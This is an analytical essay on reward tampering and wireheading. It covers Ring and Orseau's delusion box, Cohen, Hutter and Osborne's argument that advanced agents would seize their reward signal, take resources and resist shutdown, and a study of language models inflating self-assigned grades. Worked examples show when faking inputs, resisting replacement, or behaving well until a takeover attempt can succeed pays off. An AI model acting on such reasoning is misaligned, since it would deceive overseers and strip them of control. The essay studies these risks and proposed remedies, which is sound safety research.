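This result concerns an agent that chooses actions to maximize its prediction accuracy. Solomonoff's predictor and a language model that learns to predict internet text, unlike this agent, take their data as given and don't choose actions to make the next input easier to predict.

Unlike the reward agent, both of these agents have to replace their observations, so they can't observe the rest of the world while they use the box.

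### Why the knowledge agent mostly leaves the box alone

The knowledge agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Suppose eight programs with equal weight, totaling 1, still fit the robot's history. They all contain a box and differ only in which of eight rooms has a leaking pipe. If the robot programs the box to show a blank wall, all eight programs predict a blank wall, so none is ruled out and the score, which is minus the total weight of the remaining programs, stays at −1. If the robot looks for damp instead, and each look rules out half of the remaining rooms, three looks leave one program and a score of −1/8.

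An input that the agent has written for itself gives it no information about the inner environment. In Ring and Orseau's analysis, using the box cannot reduce the total weight of the environments still consistent with the agent's observations below that of the whole class of environments with a box, while real observations can reduce it toward the weight of the one true environment. Ring and Orseau conclude only that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box." It might well use the box briefly, for instance to find out whether there is one.

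Here, the "optimal" version of each agent is the one that already knows which environment it is in when it plans. The optimal knowledge agent still scores its history by how much an agent that didn't know the environment would learn from it. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly, but their argument is about the optimal one.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" concludes that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited for artificial general intelligence. This goes well beyond the argument, because the agent's immunity to the delusion box is no evidence that it would be safe or useful. The agent gathers real information, as designed, but nothing in the design concerns clean floors or what people want. It doesn't even favor useful information. If a television shows static, each unpredictable dot rules out about half of the remaining programs that might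 describe the agent's environment, so by this measure an hour of static could be worth more than finding a leak. A household robot with this design could also learn a great deal by taking the house apart.

### What the box exploits

The goal and prediction agents use the box as well as the reward agent, so the cause is wider than the hedonist assumption. All three have input-based goals, and the box lets an agent decide what its inputs will be. For the designer, reward, pictures of the kitchen and correct predictions were all connected with something in the house, but the utility functions mention only the reward, pictures and predictions themselves. Ring and Orseau write that these agents are interested only in "some inner value" and not in the environment itself.

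Removing the reward channel from AIXI and scoring its observations directly would not solve the delusion-box problem. An agent can choose the delusion box without the hedonist assumption, but the assumption makes this result particularly easy to get, because a single number is simpler to forge than a series of pictures.

The knowledge agent complicates this diagnosis. Its score is also computed from its history, and no term in it refers directly to the state of the house. But the history contains the agent's actions as well as its inputs, including every program it has sent to the box. A picture of a damp wall rules out some environments if it came from the camera but none if the agent programmed the box to show it, so the picture's score depends on its source. The reward agent gives a 1 the same score whether it came from the owner or the box. An agent whose utility function uses only the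 history can therefore avoid the delusion box if the function gives no credit for inputs the agent programmed the box to produce.

Finding such a function for an ordinary task is a separate problem. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* argues that designers can prevent an agent from deluding itself by instead giving it a goal defined on its learned model of the world.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

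A robot that sits in its dock and gives itself maximum reward is useless but not obviously dangerous. The second half of Ring and Orseau's paper gives a reason it might become dangerous. Up to that point, nothing can damage their agents, so the agents have nothing to lose by using the box. AIXI has the same limitation. Yudkowsky observed in the 2004 message that AIXI cannot model how hitting itself over the head with a hammer would affect its thinking. *The Problem with AIXI* lists "immortalism" among the signs that AIXI treats itself as sealed off from the world. Ring and Orseau had to change the model to study an agent that can die.

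The inner environment stores the agent's code and can read and rewrite it. A computer outside the environment, with unlimited speed, runs whatever code is stored there. Each action gains a third part, in which the agent proposes a new version of its code, and each percept comes with the code that will choose the next action. The agent takes all this into account when it plans. If it foresees that another program will replace it, it works out what that program would do and scores the consequences with its original utility function.

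For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose score at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 if it isn't. They argue that, under certain conditions, the optimal reward agent with a delusion box makes the same choices as the optimal survival agent.

The conditions are quite restrictive. The agent's program can only be either the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The box must also be able to change the reward without losing anything the inner environment sends, so that the agent can fake its reward and still see its surroundings. The agent is again the optimal version, which knows its environment.

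Under these conditions, as long as the original code is running, it sets the box to give a reward of 1. If the simpleton has replaced the code, the reward is 0. The reward is therefore 1 at exactly the steps where the code has survived, and two agents with the same scores and the same horizon will choose the same actions.

In a numerical example, the robot plans 100 steps ahead and can work on the stairs or stay in its dock. Working on the stairs gives a reward of 0.9 per step, but each step carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that permanently replaces the robot's code with the simpleton. Staying in the dock gives a reward of 0.2 per step and is safe. If the robot works on the stairs, its code lasts for about 62.8 of the 100 steps on average.

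| Choice | Expected reward without the box | Expected reward with the box | Survival agent's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 56.5 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Dock | 20 | 100 | 100 |

The robot accepts the risk without the box because working brings so much more reward. Once it has the box, every job gives a reward of 1, so only the risk matters and the robot stays in its dock. The owner can no longer tempt it out by offering more reward. She could still influence it by threatening to replace its code, but then the robot would have a reason to take away her ability to do so.

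The reward agent avoids replacement only because the simpleton would turn the reward off. If the replacement program kept the box set to 1, the original agent would have no reason to avoid it, because it counts rewards that arrive after its replacement and would predict a full score either way. In practice, though, an owner who finds her robot idle would probably reprogram it to get it away from the box, and a replacement of that kind is close enough to the simpleton for the argument to apply. I think Ring and Orseau's claim that the argument has a more general meaning is reasonable, even though the strict equivalence holds only in their special case.

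The other mortal agents are harder to predict. The goal agent has to blind itself to use the box, and then it can't watch for danger. Ring and Orseau think two outcomes are likely. The agent may first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box long enough to reach its goal. Or it may pursue its goal in the inner environment, unless that is more dangerous. So the risk of death can sometimes lead this agent to pursue its goal without the box, but it doesn't have that effect on the reward agent. The prediction agent has a similar conflict, since it needs information to stay alive but makes errors whenever it lets information in.

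The knowledge agent also has to preserve its code, because the simpleton would not choose informative actions, but survival alone is not enough for it. Ring and Orseau illustrate this with a related agent that scores 1 whenever an input surprises it. This agent must stay intact to be surprised, but it does not score while looking at a wall it has already seen. Mortality makes such an agent more timid but does not make it a survival agent.

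In the delusion-box model, the agent remembers its whole history perfectly, including what it told the box to do. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops that assumption and lets the environment modify the agent's memory. It shows that in some environments an agent can then be optimal only if its behavior is truly random. Their *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) also lets the environment compute the agent, and proposes a measure of intelligence for such agents.

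### From optimal agents to learning agents

Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and the support for them "arguments", and say they give proofs where they can. Some results are more secure than others. The thresholds for the reward and goal agents follow by simple algebra from the definitions and the agent's belief in the box. The survival and knowledge-seeking results apply to optimal agents, and Ring and Orseau only expect learning agents to approach the same behavior in the long run.

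There are good reasons to doubt that learning agents will always find the delusion box. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors can keep AIXI on one policy for its whole life, and a robot that never departs from its cleaning routine may never discover a box. Ring and Orseau's own paper describes a similar case, in which an environment deletes the survival agent's code for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, then restores it on the next. Once the agent gives this environment enough weight, it will never take that action again, so it will never find out if the action later becomes harmless. Orseau had used the same technique to show that AIXI can stop exploring. A learning agent could therefore avoid the delusion box only because it had stopped trying new actions.

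Ring and Orseau set this possibility aside in a footnote. The learning agent doesn't know at the start that its actions include a program for a box, but they assume it has explored enough to make its probability that the box exists "as high as needed". Their results therefore show what an agent would do if it believed in the box, but not how likely it is to acquire that belief.

An agent that is willing to experiment can easily acquire the belief. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that a certain setting controls its inputs. It uses the setting to request a particular pattern of 20 black and white dots, which would appear by chance about once in a million tries. If the pattern appears, this single test raises the probability that the setting works to about 0.999, above both thresholds calculated for the reward agent. It is less clear why an agent that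 has only ever earned reward by cleaning would think of its reward as something separate from the cleaning. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne later started from this question when they argued that advanced agents would intervene in the provision of their reward.

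## Why would an advanced agent intervene in the provision of its reward?

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would try to control the equipment that delivers its reward, even if it had only ever earned reward by doing its task. To get more reward, an agent has to work out what causes it, and one possible cause is the equipment itself. According to the paper, a sufficiently advanced agent would think of this possibility, test it and find it correct.

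### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is always right, so if something goes wrong, the reason isn't the difficulty of measuring what people care about. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Designers can give a chess program a complete model of chess, but nobody has such a model of the world, so this agent has to learn how its actions affect the number.

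In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea, the hosts asked Cohen why we can't just tell the agent to make the world better. He replied that he had seen no convincing way to turn a line of text into a program that chooses actions as the text intends, though he did not call it impossible. Language models now follow written instructions quite well, but their developers get this behavior partly by training on rewards, so what an agent learns from reward still matters.

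After a while the agent has a record of past rewards and at least two hypotheses that explain it. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the box displays, and the proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera records. More generally, a distal hypothesis explains past reward by the state of the world that the designer meant to reward, and a proximal hypothesis explains it by the physical signal that indicates that state. Cohen took the terms from the problem of distal content in the philosophy of mind. When a frog sees a fly, light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, and philosophers ask why the frog's perception should represent the fly and not the pattern.

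Both hypotheses fit the record perfectly, because whenever the box displayed 0.8, the camera saw 0.8. If the agent never tampers, it will only collect more data that fit both. But it can write a 1 on a sheet of paper and hold it between the box and the camera. If the box displays 0.8 and the agent receives 1, the distal hypothesis is false. The designers could have predicted this result, since they built the system to pass on whatever the camera sees. The agent now maximizes the number the camera sees, and the sheet of paper does that better than any improvement to the world.

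The argument also works without the magic box. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile, and that might glue a photograph of a smiling person onto the lens.

### Six assumptions

The argument rests on six assumptions about the agent and its situation.

| | Assumption | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
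| 1 | An advanced agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do. | The agent thinks of the proximal hypothesis. |
| 2 | It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them. | It pays for information that is worth the price. |
| 3 | It probably has no large built-in bias against the proximal hypothesis and in favor of the distal one. | The proximal hypothesis keeps enough probability to be worth testing. |
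| 4 | A test costs little, whichever hypothesis is true. | The agent runs the test. |
| 5 | If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it. | Some plan gives the agent lasting control of the signal. |
| 6 | An advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win. | People cannot stop it. |

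If assumptions 1 to 4 hold, the agent runs the test and adopts the proximal hypothesis. The prediction of catastrophe also depends on assumptions 5 and 6, which are about what the agent can then do.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne illustrate the assumption about generating hypotheses with an agent that treats a depressed patient. The agent could hardly do better than a human therapist if it were worse at guessing the cause of the depression. On the podcast, Cohen described an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few plays of each game to find out what earns points. Cohen later claimed more generally, in a forum comment, that an advanced agent will probably have to test rival models of which events in the world lead to reinforcement, or it will fail at certain tasks.

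These examples support the claim that a versatile agent must be able to learn from reward what it should do, but they don't settle which hypotheses it will consider. A video game player can investigate every coin and door in a game without thinking about the cable behind the screen. Cohen argues that people have thought of the proximal hypothesis, so an agent at least as good at generating hypotheses should think of it too. This is reasonable if the agent is already considering where its reward comes from, but Cohen and the researcher Alex Turner disagree about whether trained agents pursue reward at all.

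Cohen has designed an agent that violates the assumption about rational learning, so the assumption isn't trivially true. This agent keeps several models of the world that fit its past and judges each plan by the model that predicts the worst outcome. Some model will predict disaster for any plan unlike what the agent has seen, so it sticks to familiar actions or asks a human mentor to act for it. It might never hold up the paper, since one of its models could predict very low reward for blocking the camera. But without a special effort to build such agents, Cohen expects progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that test hypotheses whenever doing so is worthwhile.

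### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent earns 0.8 a step by ordinary work and gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01. The test takes one step and costs the agent 0.1 of reward, because it has to stop working to find some paper. If the proximal hypothesis is true, the agent can hold up a 1 from then on and gain an extra 0.2 a step. If it is false, the agent goes back to work. With n steps left, including the test, the expected benefit is

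0.01 × 0.2 × (n − 1) = 0.002(n − 1).

With 1,000 steps left, this is about 2, or twenty times what the agent loses by running the test. With five steps left, it is 0.008, less than a tenth of that loss. So an agent that plans 1,000 steps ahead runs the test, but one with the same beliefs that plans five steps ahead does not. The break-even point is 51 steps.

AIXI tried the reward button on little evidence for a similar reason, though it was unsure how well a press would work. This agent knows exactly what the paper will do to the picture, but is unsure whether its reward depends on the picture or the box.

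Cohen therefore treats a short planning horizon as a remedy. An agent that counts only its next few rewards would spend a large part of the time it cares about on the experiment, so the assumption that experimenting sacrifices little reward would fail.

A short horizon does not always prevent tampering. If a scrap of paper is lying in front of the agent and the test reduces its reward by only 0.005, even the agent with five steps left will run the test. An agent may also learn about the camera by accident, for example when a visitor in a numbered football shirt walks past. It then needs no test, and tampering brings an extra 0.2 at every remaining step, however few. A short horizon more reliably prevents long projects, because an agent that counts only the next hour's reward gains nothing from power that would take a year to acquire.

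Even this depends on the hour ending on time. Cohen worries about an agent that could break the clock, so that the signal to stop never came and rewards kept arriving. The horizon must therefore be shorter than the time the agent would need to break the clock, which may be much less than the time needed to take over the world.

Cohen has proposed combining a short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator goes in with the agent, asks it questions and rewards its answers, and the agent counts only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It can still learn from earlier sessions, because the horizon limits the rewards it plans for, not the experiences it remembers. The agent might manipulate the operator into giving undeserved rewards, but Cohen considers this bad rather than disastrous, since the agent has no reason to care what the operator does after leaving. A well-built room would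 also undermine assumption 5, because its designers might be able to show that nothing the agent does can affect the outside world before the door opens.

Another way to prevent the test is to stop giving the agent rewards and tell it so. It can then only maximize the reward it *would* have received, and it can't run an experiment to find out which hypothesis is right, so it neither becomes certain of the proximal hypothesis nor discards it. Cohen argues that it would maximize an average of the two goals, weighted by their probabilities. A capable enough agent could nearly achieve both by keeping a 1 in front of the camera, defending it with vast resources, and using other vast resources to improve the world.

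### What the agent is assumed to want

Nothing in the argument requires the agent to value the number at the camera from the start. It may begin by working hard to improve the world, and if it were sure of the distal hypothesis it would carry on. On Hear This Idea, Cohen described reward as an observation that the agent's algorithm treats as "evidence about its goal". The argument assumes that the agent goes on treating reward this way for as long as it runs, and that it acts to maximize whatever explains the rewards. For the agent with the camera, the value of a plan is

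P(distal) × (expected number on the box) + P(proximal) × (expected number at the camera).

Each expected number is also the reward that the corresponding hypothesis predicts, so the whole expression is the expected reward averaged over two models of the environment. AIXI would calculate the same thing if these were the only two programs that fit its history. "Learning its goal from reward" and "maximizing reward without knowing what causes it" therefore describe the same calculation. So the hedonist assumption remains, although the agent doesn't initially value any particular piece of equipment.

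The assumption determines how the agent interprets the test result. The box displays 0.8, the paper in front of the camera shows 1, and the agent receives a reward of 1. Cohen's agent concludes that it should have been aiming at the camera's number all along. An agent whose goal is a good world, and which uses the number to find out how good the world is, would conclude that the paper is blocking its view and take it down. Both agents have learned the same fact about the camera, but only the second can regard a reward as mistaken.

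A nurse who holds a thermometer against a lamp learns that the reading depends on the thermometer's temperature and not on the patient's health. She doesn't conclude that her job is to produce good readings. Similarly, the experiment with the paper refutes a hypothesis about what causes reward, but not one about the agent's goal unless the designer has stipulated that the goal is whatever causes reward.

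Cohen considers agents like this because many useful tasks require an agent to keep finding out what people want from it. Some of its observations must carry that information, and every observation arrives through a physical channel that the agent might interfere with. He applies the same reasoning to inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent watches what people do and infers their goal. Such an agent could suppose that people act to improve their lives, but it could also suppose that they act to get human-like actions recorded on its computer, because every action it has learned from had that effect.

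### How much probability would the proximal hypothesis get?

The agent's initial bias matters a great deal because the two hypotheses have predicted the same rewards. Their relative probability does not change until the agent runs a test or some other event distinguishes them.

Cohen gives an example of an agent for which the argument fails, one that has only seen chessboards and played chess. On its distal hypothesis, the world is a chessboard and reward comes from winning. (Cohen would say the same of an agent that "just wants to win".) A proximal hypothesis would have to describe the planet Earth, a computer that simulates a chess game, and a memory cell that records the winner. This is so much more complicated that the agent would spend no effort on it. It is also unclear how the agent could test it, unless it could use its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching.

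AIXI halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of program length, so the required bias can be measured in bits. In the worked example, an agent with 1,000 steps left runs the test if the proximal hypothesis has a probability above about 1 in 2,000. The probability falls below that if the proximal program is 11 bits longer than the distal one. With a million steps left, the proximal program has to be 21 bits longer. Describing the Earth and a computer takes far more than 21 bits, so the chess agent would leave its reward alone over any realistic horizon.

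By contrast, an agent that works in an office or a factory already needs a detailed model of cameras, computers and people to do its job. Once it has that model, "reward is what the camera sees" may take no more bits to express than "reward is what the box displays". This is Cohen's main reason for expecting assumption 3 to hold for the agents that people will pay for. He also expects developers to give many of these agents a ready-made model of the world at the start.

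One of the podcast hosts suggested that designers could create the missing bias by holding up papers in front of the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen pointed out that telling the agent this requires another signal, such as a button. The agent can then revise its proximal hypothesis so that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. This is slightly more complicated than before, while the distal hypothesis is unchanged. Cohen thought that adding enough exceptions might lead the agent to stop taking the proximal hypothesis seriously, and he wanted someone to look into it. But the hypothesis that reward is whatever the computer finally records as reward already covers every exception, so adding more doesn't make it more complicated.

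Cohen also argues that an agent which dismissed the proximal hypothesis without evidence would be dogmatic, and would probably dismiss many other reasonable hypotheses too, making it less competent. But a bias can be narrow. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, for example, keep an agent from ever taking certain actions without spoiling its predictions about the actions it does take. Similarly, a bias that affected only the agent's beliefs about what produces its reward would reduce its reward only where the box and the camera disagree, and designers would be happy with that loss. Cohen's argument gives a reason to think that competent agents won't have this bias by accident, but no reason to think that designers couldn't build it in.

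Cohen has also estimated how likely the assumption is to fail, deliberately erring on the side of optimism. He considers the extremely advanced agents that people might run without trying to avoid his argument. He gives a 25 percent chance that the assumption fails for at least 35 percent of them, a 10 percent chance that it fails for at least 75 percent, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent. He bases these figures on personal judgment rather than a model. He also gives a 10 percent chance that every one of these agents violates at least one of the six assumptions. This last estimate matters most for safety because, on his account, a single agent that satisfies all six would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

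### From tampering to taking resources

Holding a sheet of paper in front of a camera doesn't threaten anyone. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter treat the danger as a further step, which assumes that an agent could gain a great deal of power and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a direct contest.

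An agent with a long horizon needs power because people would object to what it was doing. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and its operators would switch it off ten steps after it began tampering openly. It would collect a total reward of about 10, compared with 800 for ordinary work. If it cannot defend itself, it is better off working. Now suppose it could try to seize lasting control of the signal, with probability q of success, and that it would be switched off after ten steps if it failed. Trying is worthwhile if

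1000q + 10(1 − q) > 800,

which requires q to be above about 0.8. An agent that gives itself an even chance of success will go on working, perhaps for years, and start the attempt only if its chances improve. Its good behavior until then would be poor evidence about its goal. Cohen agrees that tampering in a way that looks bad, without taking over, would be a poor plan for an agent that wants reward in the long term.

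The same applies to the initial test. If the operators would switch the agent off for holding up the paper even once, the agent would lose nearly all the reward it could have earned later, rather than 0.1. To assume that the test sacrifices little reward is therefore to assume that people will overlook or forgive it.

One of the podcast hosts objected that the agent could simply change the memory cell that stores its reward, which seems much easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that the agent would have to do both, because otherwise someone would shut it down the next day. It would also keep going after people were no longer a threat. Cohen said it would build a comet-defense system if that raised its chance of a million years of maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If each year counts as one step and a collision would eliminate all million, the system adds 0.9 to the agent's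 expected total reward. People would think the gain far too small to justify the energy, but the agent has no reason to save energy unless using it reduces its reward. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the agent would compete with people for every joule of usable energy and leave none for growing food.

This conclusion is more fragile than the prediction of tampering. It requires an agent with a very long horizon that never regards its reward as secure enough, and whose designers have not penalized its use of resources. Large projects also carry risks. Cohen himself says that once the agent was almost certain of maximal reward, it would become wary of doing things nobody had done before, such as taking its own computer apart. The same caution might lead it to leave some of the world's energy unused, though not necessarily enough for people.

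An agent doesn't need to believe the proximal hypothesis to seek power either. Cohen accepts that an agent convinced of the distal hypothesis might do so to keep the number on the box high. This would be good by definition with a magic box, since a takeover that made the world worse would lower the number. It might not be good if the number were an ordinary measure of success, such as how many dustbags had been filled.

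Cohen argues that if people used other advanced agents as guards, any that satisfied the first four assumptions would also want to control their own reward. The most capable agent could offer to take over and give them all maximal reward forever, and in Cohen's view they would have no reason to refuse. But a guard that receives a reward of 0.8 per step for honest work, and expects its operators to switch it off if the plan fails, would accept only if it thought the plan more than about 80 percent likely to succeed and trusted the agent proposing it.

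Developers could also make a takeover attempt less attractive. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that they should consider giving an AI what it wants when this takes few resources, for instance a high score from a grader, as long as they haven't caught it behaving dangerously. Suppose they give the agent a reward of 1 at every step for good behavior, and it thinks there is a 5 percent chance that they will break their promise and give it nothing. Its expected reward from cooperating is 950, so it would attempt a takeover only if it thought its chance of success was at least about 95 percent. This makes an attempt less likely, but an agent that is confident enough could still make one.

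### Agents that already want reward

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) compare the agent to a bear cub whose trainer rewards good behavior with fish. When the cub grows into a grizzly, it realizes that it can take the fish from the trainer's hands and loses interest in the trainer's wishes. For an AI, the fish corresponds to the reward stored at a location in computer memory. An agent that understood its own training would see that each past success put a high value in that location. If it is "reward-motivated", they argue, it would be justified in concluding that it only needs to write the value there itself.

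This agent might not need to run the experiment with the sheet of paper, because it knows enough about how the computer works to predict the result. Bengio and his colleagues also expect a trained agent to keep pursuing the rewards it anticipates after its developers stop providing them, when Cohen's test would be impossible.

But an agent can know what determines its reward without wanting reward, and the argument assumes that the agent wants reward. In the analogy, the bear wanted fish all along, and only its strength changed. If it had come to enjoy the tricks for their own sake as a cub, growing stronger would have given it no reason to stop. The analogy shows what a reward-motivated animal would do once it was strong enough, but it isn't evidence that training with rewards produces a reward-motivated agent.

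Bengio and colleagues classify tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, in which an AI learns a goal that fits its training but later departs from the intended goal. They also call it the uniquely correct way to generalize. Both descriptions can hold if tampering violates the designer's intentions but is correct by the measure used in training. They cite the 2022 paper for the claim that, under "mild assumptions", the policy with the highest long-term expected reward is one that tampers. If lasting control of the signal is possible, this is plausible as a claim about which policy scores highest. Predicting what an actual agent will do also requires assuming that it looks for that policy, which Cohen's chess player would not do.

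Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, explicitly assume that their agent optimizes only the reward it observes, which is the hedonist assumption. They prove that if an action producing the maximum reward of 1 is always available, and no honest action has an expected reward above some r less than 1, then manipulating the reward is better than any honest action by at least 1 − r. This holds however heavily the agent discounts the future, so a short horizon does not remove the incentive to manipulate. The optimal policy already accounts for the exploit, so the agent does not need to test whether it works.

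*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) observes that in most work on reward tampering, exploiting the reward is already the best policy by the agent's own measure, and the question is whether agents find the exploit. Agents can find one without any of the reasoning Cohen describes. Africa and Ting trained two small language models to do a task and then grade their own answers, with the grade as the reward. When one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote summaries, its reward climbed to about 0.95 while its score on an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. The training algorithm could cause this just by making high grades more likely, even if the model had no idea where its reward came from. Some of the inflation had another cause, since models whose grades didn't affect their reward still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grade was the reward.

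## Is "maximizing reward" more than a name for pursuing any goal?

Defining "reward" as whatever an agent tries to get makes it true that a capable agent must want reward. But every agent with a goal maximizes reward in that sense, so the claim no longer predicts what any of them will do. Philosophers have been making this objection to psychological hedonism for three hundred years.

### How to make hedonism true and empty

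In *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), the Anglican bishop Joseph Butler considered the idea that all desire is self-love, because each desire and the pleasure of satisfying it are the person's own. He replied that if we speak this way, no creature could act from anything but self-love. We would then have no words for the difference everyone recognizes between a man who coolly works out his own advantage and a man who runs to certain ruin for revenge or for a friend.

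Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, separates the claim that every voluntary action comes from a motive of the agent's own from the claim that this motive is always selfish. The first claim is a tautology, so it implies nothing about what people want. He also points out that "pleasure" has two meanings. If it means a pleasant sensation, like that of a hot bath, then hedonism is a genuine hypothesis but a false one, because people often take baths just to get clean. If it means the satisfaction of getting what one wants, the theory can never be fully stated, because people would desire only the satisfaction of their desires, which would themselves be desires for satisfaction, and so on without end.

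A theorist could fall into the same regress by defining an agent's utility as its total reward and its reward as whatever raises its utility. That description fits an agent that wants to lose at chess as well as one that wants to win. AIXI avoids the regress because its reward is a particular number that it receives in its percept. Like Feinberg's pleasant sensation, this reward is a specific thing, so the claim that an actual machine maximizes it could turn out to be false.

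*Butler's Stone* (Tilley, 2018) describes reductive hedonists, who hold that every desire literally is a desire for pleasure. If you say you want a new watch, they take you to mean that you want the pleasure you connect with owning one. Butler argued that we enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone only because we already have an appetite for food. Tilley shows that this doesn't refute reductive hedonists, since they can reinterpret this appetite as an appetite for the pleasure we connect with food. They can do this with any example, so it is more useful to look for a case in which a person or a machine can have the thing without the pleasure, or the reverse.

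### An agent that is certain about chess

Cohen makes a similar claim about reward, which he defined on Hear This Idea as what a reinforcement learning agent is supposed to maximize. He would say that a certain chess program believes reward comes from winning, while someone else would say that it just wants to win. In his view, both speakers are "saying the same thing if we are convinced."

The claim is strongest for an agent that is completely certain that it gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. For any plan, it then calculates

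expected reward = 1 × P(win) + 0 × P(no win) = P(win).

An agent that just wants to win also ranks its plans by P(win), so the two agents will choose the same moves if they have the same beliefs about chess. They will also respond in the same way to any new option, because the certain agent expects reward only from a win. The two cleaning robots were less alike, since they behaved the same way only while the remote was out of reach.

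Cohen prefers to speak of reward because it draws attention to the enormous built-in bias the agent must have toward one hypothesis about where reward comes from. A designer who thinks in these terms will ask whether the system really has that bias. If a chatbot never considers that reward could be anything other than hearing words like "perfect, that's great", Cohen likewise calls it a reward maximizer with a very strong bias about what reward is.

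### Translating utility into reward and back

The translation works for goals of all kinds. Let u be any utility function on histories, let hₖ be the history after k steps, and let h₀ be the empty history. Define the reward at each step as the change in utility:

rₖ = u(hₖ) − u(hₖ₋₁).

The total reward over n steps is then

[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ) − u(h₀),

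because all the terms in between cancel. If a robot's utility goes from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.5, and then down to 0.4 when it knocks over a plant, its rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.4. Since u(h₀) is the same whatever the agent does, the policy with the highest expected total reward is also the one with the highest expected utility.

Going the other way takes no work, because maximizing reward is already a special case of maximizing utility. If γₜ is the weight on rₜ, the reward received at step t, the utility function is

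u(h) = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + …

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives this sum as one example among many. So for an agent with a finite life, a theorist can describe any such goal in either vocabulary.

But "reward" refers to different things in the two directions. In the first, the theorist calculates the rewards from a utility function that the agent already has, so the agent doesn't need to receive them. In the second, the rewards are already in the history because they arrived with the agent's percepts, and the utility function adds them up. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, construct rewards in the first way and note that an agent generally can't compute this reward from its latest observation, because it depends on the whole history. An agent with limited memory might not be able to compute it.

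Feinberg makes a similar point about a story in which Abraham Lincoln rescued some drowning piglets and then said he did it selfishly, for his own peace of mind. Feinberg argues that saving the piglets could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared what happened to them. Similarly, defining reward as an increase in utility presupposes a utility function, which can be about piglets or clean floors.

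Suppose the designers have the robot write each of these calculated rewards into a memory cell, and it finds out how to overwrite the cell with a 1. It evaluates this plan as it does any other, by predicting the history that would result and applying u. If u gives no credit for the contents of the cell, overwriting it gains nothing. The translation therefore doesn't show that every agent with a goal has a reason to tamper with a reward signal. (The robot might still tamper with something else. If u counts pictures of clean floors, the robot has a reason to fake the pictures, as Ring and Orseau's goal agent does.)

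### Two chess agents and a button

Two hypothetical chess programs each have ten games left and win any game with probability 0.6. After each game, a cable sends the program a 1 for a win and a 0 for anything else. One program, the collector, tries to maximize the total from the cable. The other, the player, tries to maximize the number of games it wins, which it can see on the board. We assume that neither can fake the board. So far they have chosen the same moves.

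Someone now installs a button that sets the signal to 1 for all ten games, whatever the results. Pressing it takes so long that the program runs out of time and loses the first game.

| | Play all ten games | Press the button |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total from the cable | 6 | 10 |
| Expected number of wins | 6 | 5.4 |

The collector presses the button and the player doesn't. We can still translate the player's utility into reward by making each reward equal to the change in its number of wins. If it pressed the button, it would get 0 for the lost game and an average of 0.6 for each of the other nine, or 5.4 in total. It would therefore "maximize reward" in this sense by leaving the button alone. Someone who knew only that both programs maximize reward could not tell which one would press the button. Butler complained that using a term this broadly leaves us without words for such differences.

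Cohen asks whether an agent could maximize reward far better than any person without trying to maximize it. Before the button appeared, the player did just as well as the collector by trying to win. With the button there, an agent that only tries to win can't collect all ten points. Cohen's question is therefore a good one about agents that get high reward even where it conflicts with the task, but much weaker about agents that get it by doing the task well.

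A third program, like the collector, plans for the total from the cable, but it is certain that only wins produce a 1. It doesn't press the button, because it too expects only 5.4 from doing so. So Cohen is right that it behaves like the player. But suppose a bystander presses the button for it, and it loses a game and receives a 1. It had given this event a probability of zero, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what it should believe next.

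The program could instead be *almost* certain that reward comes from winning, with a random error that rewards one loss in a thousand. It gives a probability of one in a billion to the alternative, that the button controls the reward. Each rewarded loss is then a thousand times more likely if the button controls the reward. After three rewarded losses the two hypotheses are equally likely, and after a fourth the odds are a thousand to one in favor of the button. From then on the program behaves like the collector. The player can draw the same conclusion from the same four losses, but it will keep trying to win.

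So a belief that reward comes from winning can stand in for the goal of winning only as long as no evidence changes the belief. This also limits Cohen's point about bias. The third program does need an enormous bias to keep it at the chessboard, and a designer should worry about losing it. The player needs no bias about the cable, because knowing how the button works gives it no reason to press. (It does need to have winning as its goal, and the translation doesn't explain how a designer could give it one.)

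### What the reward hypothesis requires

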